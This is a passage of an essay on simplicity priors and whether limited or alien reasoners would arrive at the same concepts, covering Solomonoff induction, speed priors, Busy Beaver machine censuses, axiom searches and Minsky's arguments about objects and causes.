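If simplicity depends on the language, a simplicity prior may only reflect what is easy to express in its language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) applies this objection to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if someone has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it and it is blue. After ten green emeralds have been observed, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the eleventh.

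If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, "all green" is an endless row of 0s, and "all grue" is ten 0s followed by endless 1s. In the programming language Python, a program that prints the first row takes two lines, while one that prints the second needs a counter and an extra loop. But another general-purpose language could have the second pattern built in, which would make the second program shorter, and the theory so far gives no reason to choose Python over that language.

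The error bound gives a partial answer. An eleventh green emerald refutes this version of "grue", but a perverse language might also give high weight to versions that switch after eleven or twelve emeralds. It can't give high weight to every version, because the weights must add up to no more than 1. But it can do so for enough of them to keep a reasoner wrong for a while, and a resource-limited reasoner may never see enough emeralds to rule them out.

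*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, which a reasoner can avoid by putting everything it already knows before the new data. This works well for two scientists who have read the same books, but it helps less with aliens, whose background knowledge would differ from ours. The guarantee of agreement covers reasoners who have seen the same data.

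Averaging over every possible machine doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over reference machines and shows that this produces the same class of priors as choosing a single machine. The error bounds remain finite but can be arbitrarily large for any particular sequence.

### Müller's search for a natural machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller gives an extreme example of how much a string's prior probability can depend on the machine. On a natural machine, there is almost certainly no short program for a string that records a million coin tosses, so its prior probability is about 2^−1,000,000. A second machine prints that string if its program starts with 0, and passes the rest of the program to the natural machine if it starts with 1. On this machine, the string has a prior probability of at least one half.

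Although the second machine looks rigged, it meets the standard definitions of a reference machine. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) recounts that Solomonoff required a reference machine to run any other machine's programs once a fixed string is added to the front of them. Other authors require only that its programs be at most a constant number of bits longer than any other machine's.

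Müller noticed, however, that one machine can imitate the other more easily than the reverse. The rigged machine needs one extra bit to imitate the natural one, while the natural machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. So perhaps unnatural machines are those that other machines need many bits to imitate. Müller tested this idea by feeding a machine random bits, which can make it imitate one machine after another. If this random walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is, regardless of the starting point.

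The walk from machine to machine doesn't settle. Müller constructed an endless chain of machines, each of which is very likely to turn into the next, a slightly modified copy of itself. The probability of each step approaches 1 so quickly along the chain that the walk may never leave it. Müller compares the construction to a computer virus.

The walk does settle for some restricted collections of machines, but then someone has to choose the collection. Müller shows that no choice can be uniquely natural. If we take any collection that works and relabel all its outputs with a computable rule that swaps strings, the new collection works just as well but gives different strings high probabilities. Müller connects this with describing a box of gas, where the same state gets a different string depending on whether we list the particles' positions or their velocities first. He concludes that every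 attempt to remove the dependence on machines will run into this problem.

The result rules out a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of machine, but the machines that actual reasoners resemble could still be close together. One could require the reference machine to have short translators to and from some standard machine, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people could agree on a "Schelling point", an option that stands out enough for everyone to settle on it. Each person could still use a preferred language and include a translator. But aliens would settle on the same machine only if it also stood out to them, and whether it would is close to the question that Minsky was trying to answer.

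Standish (2018), in *Why Occam's Razor*, treats the observer as the reference machine. An observer has to interpret what it sees within a finite time, so it gives many different detailed descriptions the same meaning. On this view the choice of machine isn't arbitrary, because the observer's body and senses determine it. But a bat and a human then have different reference machines, and whether short programs can translate between them is a question for biology.

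### Disagreement that need not fade

The two replies so far to worries about Solomonoff's prior are that evidence makes the choice of machine unimportant in the long run, and that real reasoners can approximate the prior even though they can't compute it. Neth argues that these replies undermine each other, because computable approximations don't have to converge.

By Putnam's argument, each computable predictor gives zero probability to some sequence that a program can generate, and different predictors can rule out different sequences. For example, one predictor treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, while another gives all its weight to an endless row of 0s. No matter how many 0s they both receive, the first gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it a probability of 1, so their predictions never get closer.

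Sterkenburg shows that any computable predictor, including these two, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's prior, given a suitable reference machine and suitable limits on the computation. To exclude predictors that aren't serious approximations, we have to say which patterns a sensible reasoner should be able to learn. A natural choice for reasoners short of time is patterns that don't take too long to compute.

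### Counting time as well as length

Leonid Levin, whose search procedure divides time among programs of different lengths, also defined a score for programs. A program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run. This equals the base-2 logarithm of the total number of steps Levin search needs to find the program.

This can reverse a preference based on length alone:

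| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 bits | 30 bits |
| Running time | 2^40 steps | 2^10 steps |
| Levin's score | 60 | 40 |

Program A gets 2^10 (about a thousand) times as much weight as program B when they are weighted by length alone, but B gets 2^20 (about a million) times as much as A under Levin's measure. A computer that takes a billion steps a second would run A in about 18 minutes and B in about a millionth of a second.

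The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a similar prior, called the speed prior. According to *The New AI*, its guiding principle is that all the things that take longer than t steps to compute should have a combined probability of at most about 1/t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that the speed prior in effect scores a program by twice its length plus the logarithm of its running time. A scores 80 and B scores 70, so B is still more probable, but only by a factor of about a thousand.

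Filan and colleagues also studied a variant that uses Levin's score directly, and proved that it makes few mistakes on any sequence that a program can compute reasonably fast. The proof uses the same halving argument as before, except that the true program's weight now shrinks as its running time grows. If a 20-bit program takes n^2 steps to print the first n bits, the variant makes at most about 60 mistakes in the first million bits and 80 in the first billion. Two reasoners with different machines would therefore agree on nearly all their predictions in the long run, as long as the pattern is quick to compute and neither machine is much slower at running the other's programs.

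This restores part of what Neth's argument undermined, but the variant can take exponential time to compute even on these easy sequences. Schmidhuber's original prior takes only polynomial time on them, and it has a similar bound on mistakes when no chance is involved.

### Different shortages, different ideas

Whether a reasoner should store answers or a rule for computing them depends on which resources it lacks. A schoolchild who memorizes 7 × 8 = 56 stores an extra fact to avoid adding 7 eight times. The rule for repeated addition is shorter than the multiplication table, but the table is faster to use. A mind with plenty of memory but little time should therefore keep the table, and one with the opposite limits should keep the rule. The two would give the same answers despite having stored different things.

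The best model also depends on how much data a reasoner has. Statisticians often judge a model by its length plus the number of bits needed to record whatever it fails to predict. A model that is 1,000 bits longer than its rival but saves a hundredth of a bit on every observation becomes the better choice after 100,000 observations. By this measure, a short-lived creature should prefer a cruder model than a long-lived one, even if both live in the same place and use the same reference machine.

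Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this sum to measure how much structure a limited observer can find. Among programs that run within a given time, they take the one with the smallest total of program length and unpredicted bits. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, and the number of unpredicted bits is the data's time-bounded entropy. Both depend on how much time the observer has.

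A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random, is an example. An observer with unlimited time can recover the seed and describe the string briefly. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with realistic limits, the string has almost as much entropy as an equally long series of coin tosses, and almost no epiplexity. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

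Finzi and colleagues also trained neural networks on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Given a starting row, the networks had to predict the row 48 steps later. They quickly mastered rule 15, which produces regular patterns, and made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random. On rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide, they kept improving and learned a lot of structure. The three rules are equally short, so a rule's length is a poor guide to what a limited observer will learn from its effects.

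In another experiment with rule 54, one kind of network had to predict the final row directly, while another could work through the intermediate steps. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and the program it learned grew longer as computing power increased. Finzi and colleagues think it was learning to recognise the moving shapes and how they collide. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step network suddenly did better with a much shorter program, probably because it could now apply the rule 48 times.

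This result supports Minsky's economic principle, because the network short of computing power seems to have needed something like objects, while the one with plenty could do without them. But it counts against the unqualified claim that limited minds hold simpler ideas, since a shortage of time led to the longer program. Finzi and colleagues expect the opposite in most natural data, where more computing should reveal more structure, because nobody has enough computing power to simulate the world from its basic laws.

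Two limited reasoners can also learn different things from the same facts if the facts arrive in a different order. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, giving some the moves first and others the final position first. The records were harder to predict when the final position came first, but the networks absorbed more structure from them. Those networks later did better than the others at judging which side was ahead, and about as well at chess puzzles.

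### Agreement on predictions

Two learners can agree on every prediction and still have different ideas. Finzi and colleagues note that two networks trained on different data can predict those data equally well but differ greatly in how well they handle new tasks. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, warn that compression can produce "compact fictions", short descriptions that work only because of a local coincidence. They argue that learners come to represent real causes when their surroundings change often enough, and in the right ways, to make such shortcuts inefficient.

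But some differences remain however the surroundings change. For example, two programs can print the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on in different ways. One uses the idea of a square, multiplying each whole number by itself. The other uses the odd numbers, starting at 1 and adding 3, then 5, then 7, then 9. Solomonoff's formula adds the two programs' weights because they print the same numbers for ever. A reasoner can therefore predict every term correctly without having the idea of a square.

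## What exhaustive searches of simple machines and axioms have found

Minsky expected anyone who searched the simplest processes to find counting early and often, and hardly ever to find something close to counting but slightly different. His own evidence came from a few thousand Turing machines. Researchers have since searched hundreds of millions of machines and thousands of axioms, covering every one below a certain size, so they could not have picked only the cases that suited them.

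### A census of five-state machines

The census comes from the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value, the largest number of steps that a five-state machine can take before it halts. To prove it, Blanchard and colleagues had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever halts. They wrote the proof in Coq, a language in which a computer checks every step.

| Outcome | Machines | Share |
|---|---|---|
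| Halts | 48,379,894 | 26.7% |
| Never halts, because it loops | 126,994,099 | 70.0% |
| Never halts, by a method based on short patterns on the tape | 6,005,142 | 3.3% |
| Never halts, by other general methods | 6,641 | under 0.01% |
| Never halts, by a proof for that machine alone | 13 | under 0.01% |

Some looping machines return to exactly the same tape, state and position. Others repeat the same moves further along the tape, like the machine that prints 010101 for ever. To find loops, a program looks for a series of steps that a machine performs twice in a row, reading the same symbols in the same states. The machine will repeat those steps for ever if the head starts both times from the same square. It will also do so if the head starts both times from the furthest point it has yet reached in one direction, because only blank tape lies ahead.

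For the remaining machines, the researchers instead look for a description that fits the blank tape, still fits after every step the machine takes, and never fits a situation in which the machine would halt. For example, if a machine halts only when it finds a gap in a row of marks, and every step turns one unbroken row into another, it will never halt, however long the row grows. The method that settled six million machines builds such descriptions from the short strings of symbols that can occur on either side of the head.

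A machine that counts for ever neither halts nor loops, because its sweeps along the tape keep getting longer. All the endless counters in the census must therefore be among the last 6,011,796 machines, or 3.3 per cent of the total. The census leaves out machines with no empty cell in their tables, so the share among all five-state machines could differ. But Minsky's impression that a great many machines are dull and a few are interesting has held up well.

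### Counting in base 2, base 3, base 3/2 and Fibonacci

Blanchard and colleagues sort the more interesting machines into families by the pictures that their tapes make over time. "Bouncers" run back and forth over a pattern that grows at a steady rate. A simple one lengthens a row of marks. "Counters" write numerals, and "double counters" keep two separate numerals on one tape. Fractals, helices and bells are named for the shapes in their pictures. The researchers warn against taking the families too seriously, because machines that do very different things can produce similar pictures.

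Many of the counters count in base 2 and some in base 3, but others count in base 3/2, where three marks in one place become two marks in the place to its left. Each place is worth one and a half times the place to its right, so six is written 210, because 2 × 9/4 + 1 × 3/2 = 6.

Other machines count in Fibonacci base, where the places are worth 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each the sum of the two before it. Seventeen is 13 + 3 + 1, so it is written 100101. Every whole number can be written in exactly one way without adjacent 1s. Some machines use a variant in which each place is worth the sum of the place just before it and the one three before it.

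This is good evidence for a weak version of Minsky's claim, because nobody designed these machines and the whole numbers turned up in them repeatedly. But a mind that came across one of these counters would also acquire its notation, which would affect what it could easily do next. Adding a number to itself in binary only carries upwards, but in Fibonacci base 5 + 5 is 8 + 2, so the sum puts one mark a place higher and another two places lower. A mind that started with Fibonacci numerals would have the same numbers as we do, but it would find addition much harder to work out.

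Blanchard and colleagues list classifying the five-state counters as future work, so nobody yet knows how many of the six million machines count, which bases they use, or how much more common binary is than other bases.

### The thirteen hardest machines

Nearly all of the 13 machines that needed their own proofs also do arithmetic. Five of them keep three rows of marks whose lengths always satisfy a linear equation, and would halt if the equation failed. Five others run two binary counters, and would halt if one of them overflowed at the wrong moment. Another runs two Fibonacci counters, and would halt if they got out of step.

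The last machine to be solved, Skelet #17, keeps a list of whole numbers and changes them by rules related to Gray code, an ordering of binary numerals in which each differs from the next in a single digit. It would halt if the first two numbers on its list were both 0 and all the others were even. The Coq proof that this never happens is almost 7,000 lines long. Skelet is the nickname of Georgi Georgiev, who published a list of 43 unsolved machines in 2003. Another machine on his list, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for about 5.4 × 10^51 steps and then settles into a loop of 8,468,569,863 steps.

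So numbers are central to 12 of the 13 descriptions. But people found these descriptions while looking for proofs, and people know how to prove things about numbers. The census doesn't rule out that a mathematician from another planet would have described the same machines in other terms.

### Near misses among the longest runs

*BB(5)*, a page by bbchallenge, the online collaboration behind the proof, lists the 20 five-state machines that run longest before halting, which allows a more direct test of sparseness. The first takes 47,176,870 steps and the second 23,554,764. The next 17 all take between 11,792,682 and 11,821,234 steps, and the twentieth takes only 2,358,064.

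Minsky would expect the large gaps. If long runs came in every length, some machine should have stopped after five million or eight million steps. Within the group of 17, however, the machines are similar but not identical. Their running times differ by at most a quarter of one per cent, yet only two take exactly the same number of steps. Each machine leaves 4,096, 4,097 or 4,098 marks on the tape.

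According to the sparseness principle, things this similar should usually be identical. A defender of Minsky could answer that the 17 machines probably share one process and differ only in how they start or finish it. That may well be true, but then we need a way to decide which differences matter, and the principle doesn't provide one.

### Antihydra

Some machines with six states are too hard for anyone to predict. One, nicknamed Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down when necessary: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303. It also keeps a score, which starts at zero, rises by two for every even number and falls by one for every odd number. Antihydra halts if the score ever drops below zero. Seven of the ten numbers above are even, so after 303 the score is 11.

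If even and odd numbers came up at random with equal probability, the score would rise by half a point per step on average, and the chance of it ever falling one point below its current level would be about 0.618. When Blanchard and colleagues were writing, the score had to fall by 1,073,720,885 points for Antihydra to halt. They therefore estimate the chance that Antihydra ever halts as 0.618 to that power, a decimal with more than 224 million zeros after the point.

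But the numbers follow a fixed rule, not chance, and as of 2025 nobody had proved that Antihydra runs forever. The question resembles the notoriously difficult Collatz problem, which is whether repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number with three times itself plus one always leads to 1. About a dozen other six-state machines look equally hard to settle, and about 2,600 six-state machines remained undecided in all.

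Antihydra, a six-state machine, is evidence for both sides. We can describe it completely with multiplication, rounding and the difference between odd and even, so arithmetic appears here too. But nobody understands its behaviour, and it has only one more state than the five-state machines, which include Fibonacci counters. Minsky accepted that sparseness must fail for complicated things, but a six-state machine can be written on one line of text, so sparseness may fail for some simple things as well.

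Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, argues that this richness is normal. He holds that almost any program whose behaviour isn't obviously simple is as sophisticated as any other, so the swirling gases of a planet perform computations as elaborate as a human brain's. In his view, alien intelligence in this sense is all around us, and we fail to recognise it because it is hard to translate into human terms. If Wolfram is right, a search through simple programs doesn't single out counting.

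The five-state census doesn't look much like that. General methods settled what all but 13 of the machines would do from a blank tape. The machines might do more on other tapes, and Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether some five-state machine could run any given program if it started on the right tape.

### Do other kinds of machine favour the same things?

So far all the evidence comes from Turing machines, and a mind might work quite differently. Hector Zenil, Jean-Paul Delahaye, Fernando Soler-Toscano and colleagues have tested how much this matters by running large numbers of small machines of different kinds and counting how often each string of 0s and 1s comes out. A theorem of Levin's implies that strings with short programs should come out often. If different kinds of machine produce the same strings most often, then roughly the same strings are simple for all of them.

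Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) covered the five-state machines in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*. They count about 26.6 trillion of these, because their machines can write either symbol as they halt. Because of symmetries, they needed to run only about 9.7 trillion, which took 18 days on 25 processors. The halting machines produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits.

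The most common outputs were 1 and 0, followed by the two-bit strings and then by 111 and 000. Among the seven-bit strings, 1111111 and 0000000 were the most common, followed by strings such as 1111110, with one different bit at the end, and then by 1010101 and 0101010. The rarest were irregular strings such as 1110100. Most people would probably put them in a similar order.

The researchers stopped each machine after 500 steps, and estimated from a fitted curve that the chance of a halting machine running longer was about 6 in 10^173. That can't be right, because the Busy Beaver winner runs for 47 million steps, and 50 of the 12 billion machines in their own sample halted between step 500 and step 5,000. But these machines are too rare to affect which strings are common.

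Soler-Toscano and colleagues then compared the result with the output of the four-state machines, which produce 1,832 strings. Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists was 0.93, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. So adding a state hardly changes the ranking. Both lists come from the same kind of machine, so we can't yet draw conclusions about other kinds.

*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) reports that two-state Turing machines and cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to their neighbours, put groups of three-bit strings in the same order. This is weak evidence that different kinds of machine agree, because there are only three groups if we ignore reversals and swaps of 0 and 1, and two random orderings of three things match one time in six.

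Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, tried longer strings and added tag systems. A tag system holds a single string. At every step it deletes a few symbols from the front and adds others at the back, depending on what it deleted. Zenil and Delahaye took 2,000 machines of each kind, ran them for 100 steps and counted the short strings in their output. These are the rank correlations:

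| String length | Turing machines and cellular automata | Turing machines and tag systems | Cellular automata and tag systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |

(For length five, the published table contains two different values for each pair.)

Zenil and Delahaye made the comparison to see whether data from the physical world look like the output of simple programs, and they stress the statistically significant correlations. But the table is discouraging for our question, because at seven bits the three kinds of machine have almost nothing in common.

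Rank correlations may understate the agreement. In the cellular automata's output, 1111 and 0000 make up 69 per cent of all four-bit strings, and the next most common string makes up about 3 per cent. The last 12 strings each make up between 1.6 and 2.6 per cent, so chance differences between samples could easily change their order. A rank correlation gives that order as much weight as the large lead of the first two strings.

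Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2017), in *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a wider range of models. These included finite-state transducers, which read a string once and have no tape to write on, and 40,000 grammars of the kind linguists use. They report that the rankings correlate at every level of computing power and come closer to the full Turing machines' ranking as power increases. They estimate that even the weakest models account for up to 60 per cent of the bias towards simple strings.

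Some of this convergence was inevitable, because several of the intermediate models are four-state Turing machines stopped after 27, 54, 81 or 107 steps, and no four-state machine that halts runs for more than 107. The grammars are a different kind of model, but their counts separate the 20 most common strings into only two groups. Between 5,131 and 5,536 grammars produce each string of one to six 0s, and between 2,688 and 2,818 produce each of the other 14. The ranking from machines that never halt drifted away from the ranking from machines that do.

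*A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) concludes from this line of work that the choice of machine matters little in practice as long as it is "natural", and that problems come from machines built to cause them. The rigged machine that Müller describes, which prints one long random string half the time, is certainly one of these. But people chose all the machines in these studies, partly because their rules are easy for people to write down. The studies do support the claim that very different machines favour constant strings, and perhaps alternating ones, but they are far from showing that all these machines would favour counting.

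### Searching through axioms

Mathematicians usually start from axioms rather than machines and see what follows, so we can also ask which axioms a blind search would find. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram points out that mathematicians have tried very few of the possible ones. Most fields of mathematics rest on a handful of axiom systems that would fit on two pages.

Wolfram Science's *Axiom Systems in the Wild* begins with systems that have a single axiom, one operation and one or two variables. A program lists the possible axioms and theorems in order of size, and a theorem prover works out which theorems follow from which axioms. Some axioms, such as a = b, make everything equal to everything else, so every statement becomes a theorem. Most of the others quickly produce many theorems.

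Wolfram then compared these systems with ones that mathematicians use. Some familiar axioms, like those of Boolean algebra (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), more or less determine what they describe. Others apply to many different things. The axioms of group theory, for example, describe any collection of moves that can be combined and undone, such as the symmetries of a snowflake or the turns of a Rubik's cube. Wolfram found both kinds among the unfamiliar systems too, and saw nothing "obviously special" about the human ones. He concludes in *A New Kind of Science* that only history explains which axioms mathematicians use.

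That conclusion goes too far, because Wolfram compared statistics about theorems and models, which wouldn't show whether a system is useful. Moves that can be combined and undone are common in the world, so any mind that handles objects has a reason to be interested in groups. By Minsky's principle of economics, that reason counts for a lot, even though the group axioms look ordinary in a list of axiom systems.

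The mathematical physicist Jonathan Gorard, working with Wolfram, ran a larger search around 2017 and described it in a series of posts in 2026. Most systems yielded nothing of interest, but group theory appeared at around number 30,000 in the list and Boolean logic at around 50,000. Topology, the study of shapes that can stretch, appeared at about 200,000 and set theory at about 800,000.

Such positions are related to program length, because picking one item out of the first 30,000 takes about 15 bits, and picking one out of the first 800,000 takes about 20. By that measure, the foundation of nearly all modern mathematics takes only about five more bits to pick out than group theory.

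Gorard also reported thousands of "alien" systems in between. He thought they were as rich as topology or set theory, but they matched nothing people had studied. He spent about six months on them and learned to manipulate their rules, but never understood what the theorems were about or why anyone would care. If he was right about how many there are, that would seriously weaken the case for sparseness, because a searching mind would find many rich systems for each one it shared with us.

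### An alien system that collapsed

Gorard posted one of the alien systems as an example. As a reply later in 2026 set it out, it has a single operation ∘ and three axioms:

- (a ∘ b) ∘ (b ∘ a) = b
- (a ∘ b) ∘ b = b ∘ (b ∘ a)
- (a ∘ (b ∘ c)) ∘ c = b ∘ (a ∘ (c ∘ a))

The reply's writer had the AI model Claude write a script for the theorem prover SPASS to check whether the axioms imply that a = b for every a and b. In less than a tenth of a second, SPASS found a 23-line proof that they do. Most of the proof shows that a ∘ b always equals b ∘ a. By the first axiom, (a ∘ b) ∘ (b ∘ a) is b and, with the letters exchanged, (b ∘ a) ∘ (a ∘ b) is a. Since order makes no difference, these two expressions are equal, so a = b.

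So the example describes a world with only one object, and there was nothing to understand. The reply suggests that many of Gorard's other systems would also collapse if someone found the right proof. One example can't establish that, and it may be an unlucky choice from a long list. But it does mean we can't assume, without checking, that the thousands of systems are rich and alien. A system that collapses only after a difficult proof has many theorems that look different from one another and hard to interpret, as a rich and alien system would.

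### 4,694 simple laws

A much more careful search suggests how common such collapses are. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to study the 4,694 laws that use one operation at most four times, such as a ∘ b = b ∘ a. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants settled all 22,028,942 questions of whether one of these laws implies another, and checked every answer by computer.

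Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496, or almost a third, imply that everything is equal. This collapse isn't always easy to see. For the law x = (y ∘ x) ∘ ((x ∘ z) ∘ z), people had only proofs found with a computer's help until the project produced a readable one. Gorard's systems had several axioms, and each extra axiom can only make a collapse more likely.

The remaining 3,198 laws don't collapse. Many are equivalent to each other, so they make up 1,414 different theories. Some theories are mirror images that differ only in the order in which we write the operation's inputs, but counting each such pair as one still leaves at least 707. Minsky argued that there are few vast worlds with small sets of rules. The rules here are about as small as rules can be, and they still allow hundreds of different theories, though by no means all of these are rich.

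The theories can also be very close together. *The Latent Space of Equational Theories* (2026) gives the example of two laws nicknamed Asterix and Obelix. Every finite structure that obeys the Asterix law also obeys the Obelix law, but some infinite structures obey only the first. Bolan and colleagues found at least 820 pairs of laws in which one implies the other for finite structures but not in general. A resource-limited reasoner that checked only finite examples, one at a time, would never discover the difference. Minsky thought near misses like this would be rare, although this kind would do no harm to a mind that dealt only with finite things.

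Some of the laws do capture familiar mathematics. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski showed that x = y ∘ (z ∘ (x ∘ (y ∘ z))) describes subtraction. If we read ∘ as a minus sign and take x = 5, y = 3 and z = 1, the right-hand side is 3 − (1 − (5 − (3 − 1))), which is 5. Every structure that obeys this law has an addition and a subtraction that follow the usual rules. The positive and negative whole numbers obey it, but so do the hours on a clock, so a mind that found Tarski's law would still have to choose between ordinary and modular arithmetic.

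Bolan and colleagues also mention single laws for Boolean logic and for groups in general. The Boolean law uses the operation six times and is number 345,169 in the project's numbering, while the group law uses it eight times and is number 42,323,216. Gorard's list had the reverse order, with group theory before Boolean logic. The order in which a searcher finds the two subjects therefore depends on how it writes axioms, just as program length depends on the reference machine. Two minds that each started at the beginning of their own list might spend a long time on different subjects.

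Some unfamiliar systems do have a meaning. Dominoes obey the law x = (y ∘ x) ∘ (x ∘ z), though it looks as meaningless as Gorard's example. Each domino is an ordered pair of numbers, and ∘ combines two dominoes laid side by side into the domino made of the two halves that touch, so [2, 5] ∘ [1, 6] is [5, 1]. If any domino y lies to the left of x = [2, 5] and any domino z lies to its right, then y ∘ x ends in 2 and x ∘ z begins with 5, so combining those two results gives [2, 5] again.

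The project discovered a wider family of structures that includes this one. In every finite case the project's members examined, the number of elements is a perfect square or twice a perfect square, but nobody has proved that this always holds. Hardly anyone had looked at this simple system before, so Gorard may have been right that there are little-studied simple systems with unsolved problems of their own, even if his example wasn't one of them.

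### AM and the language it was written in

An exhaustive search turns up far more than any limited mind could use. For example, Wolfram lists the theorems of basic logic in order of size, and textbooks name only a few of them. A limited mind therefore needs some way to judge which results are worth following up. Minsky cites a program that had one, AM, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in his 1976 doctoral thesis.

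AM began with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets, lists and ways of combining them, but no numbers. It also had some 250 rules of thumb for changing concepts and judging which were interesting. For example, if hardly anything satisfied a definition, AM might loosen it. It went on to reach the whole numbers, addition, multiplication, primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This appears to strongly support Minsky's view, since AM reached arithmetic without being given any.

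The form of AM's concepts helped it reach numbers. Each concept was a short program in the language Lisp, and one of them tested whether two lists were equal by comparing their first items and then applying the same test to the rest of each list. AM loosened this test by dropping the comparison of first items. The new test only checked that both lists ended together, so two lists needed only to have the same number of items to pass. AM came to represent that number by a list of identical marks, much like the tape of a counting machine.

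A single deletion had led from lists to numbers, but only because of how Lisp handles lists. A program in a language that stored a list as one block and compared it all at once would have had no such part to delete. The British researchers Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained in 1984 that the published accounts of AM didn't match the program well enough for outsiders to judge how it had made its discoveries. That same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded much of the point about language in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Lisp grew out of the mathematical theory of functions, so a small random change to a short Lisp program has a good chance of producing something mathematically meaningful.

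They used the same fact to explain why AM stopped finding good ideas. As its concepts became more advanced, their Lisp definitions became longer, and small changes to long definitions rarely produced anything worthwhile. AM needed a new language in which its later concepts would be short again, but it couldn't invent one.

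## Whether limited reasoners must share objects and causes

AM reached the whole numbers by changing its own definitions, without any information about the outside world. Nobody could discover dogs or thunderstorms that way. But Minsky suspected that the ideas of object, cause and goal are almost as hard to avoid as numbers. His reasons are more about how much a mind can remember than about what a search happens to find.

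### Fifty features

Suppose a scene has 50 features, each either present or absent. That allows 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion (10^15). A creature that saw a new combination every second would need about 36 million years to see them all, so in practice it would never see the same scene twice. If it stored each scene whole, nothing it learned from one would apply to the next. Minsky concludes that memory is useless without some way of grouping features so that parts of a scene become predictable. These groups are what he means by objects.

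If the 50 features belong to ten objects with five features each, each object can appear in 32 ways. The creature then has only 320 appearances to learn about, and it will soon have seen most of them many times.

This shows that a mind needs some grouping, but not which one. There are about 10^37 ways to sort 50 features into ten groups of five, and every one reduces the list to 320. Most would be useless for prediction. A dog's ears, legs and tail arrive and leave together, so seeing one helps a mind predict the others, but seeing an ear doesn't help it predict a cloud or a doorknob. Two minds will therefore settle on the same objects only if their surroundings make the same groupings useful to both.

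Thinking in terms of causes saves effort in a similar way. For Minsky, to call x the cause of y is to single out x as a feature that helps predict which actions lead to y. When many small effects add up, the number of combinations to track grows exponentially, so a mind has to find parts of the situation that mostly contain an action's effects. For example, a driver whose headlights fail can check the bulb and the fuse without thinking about the tyres.

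Subgoals save time. If a plan has ten steps with ten options at each, there are ten billion possible plans. A planner who knows a halfway point that the plan must pass through can search for each half separately, in at most 200,000 attempts. Minsky credits Allen Newell and Herbert Simon with turning this into a general method in the late 1950s. Their General Problem Solver repeatedly replaced a difficulty with smaller ones. Minsky admits that he can't prove every intelligent problem-solver must work this way, but he sees no other idea of comparable power.

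### The critic who sees scenes as wholes

Minsky argues that an animal needs less brain machinery if it divides a scene into things, because it can use the same machinery on one part after another. This matters because the animal has to carry and feed every piece of it. He is replying to an imaginary critic who asks why aliens couldn't perceive entire scenes at once, as a steady flow, without cutting them into clumsy "things with properties".

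His example of a holistic memory is the hologram, which some people had proposed as a model of the brain. A hologram stores no more than other methods do with the same resources. It can easily show whether one picture contains a copy of another, but using it to tell whether a picture contains two parts in a certain relation, such as a cup on a table, is very hard. Two holograms match only if the whole scenes are almost identical, so a creature that relied on them would again have to deal with a quadrillion separate scenes.

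This is a good argument against storing scenes undivided, but it is weaker against dividing them into parts that aren't objects. The JPEG format, for example, compresses a photograph by splitting small blocks of it into wave patterns, none of which corresponds to a cup or a table. These patterns save space, and a mind that used them could reuse them many times. But it would have trouble picking up a cup, so the case for objects rests partly on what a creature does with its body.

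Minsky also concedes that his arguments may cover only the fairly early stages of a mind's evolution, when survival, communication and control of the physical world still matter. The cellular-automaton experiment by Finzi and colleagues is consistent with this, since only the network short of computing power seemed to need anything like objects.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove part of the argument about causes. They ask what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when conditions change. A causal model records which things directly affect which others and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict what would happen if someone intervened to change one of them.

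A walker checks a barometer every morning to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The needle is a good guide until a child jams it at "storm", after which the walker carries an umbrella in sunshine. A walker who copes as well with a jammed needle as with ordinary weather must in effect know that air pressure moves the needle and brings the rain, and that the needle doesn't cause the rain.

Richens and Everitt prove a general version. Suppose an agent makes the best decision after every change that sets a variable to a fixed value or alters it by a rule that ignores the other variables, and after every random mixture of such changes. Then its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects how well it does. Exceptions require the probabilities to balance exactly.

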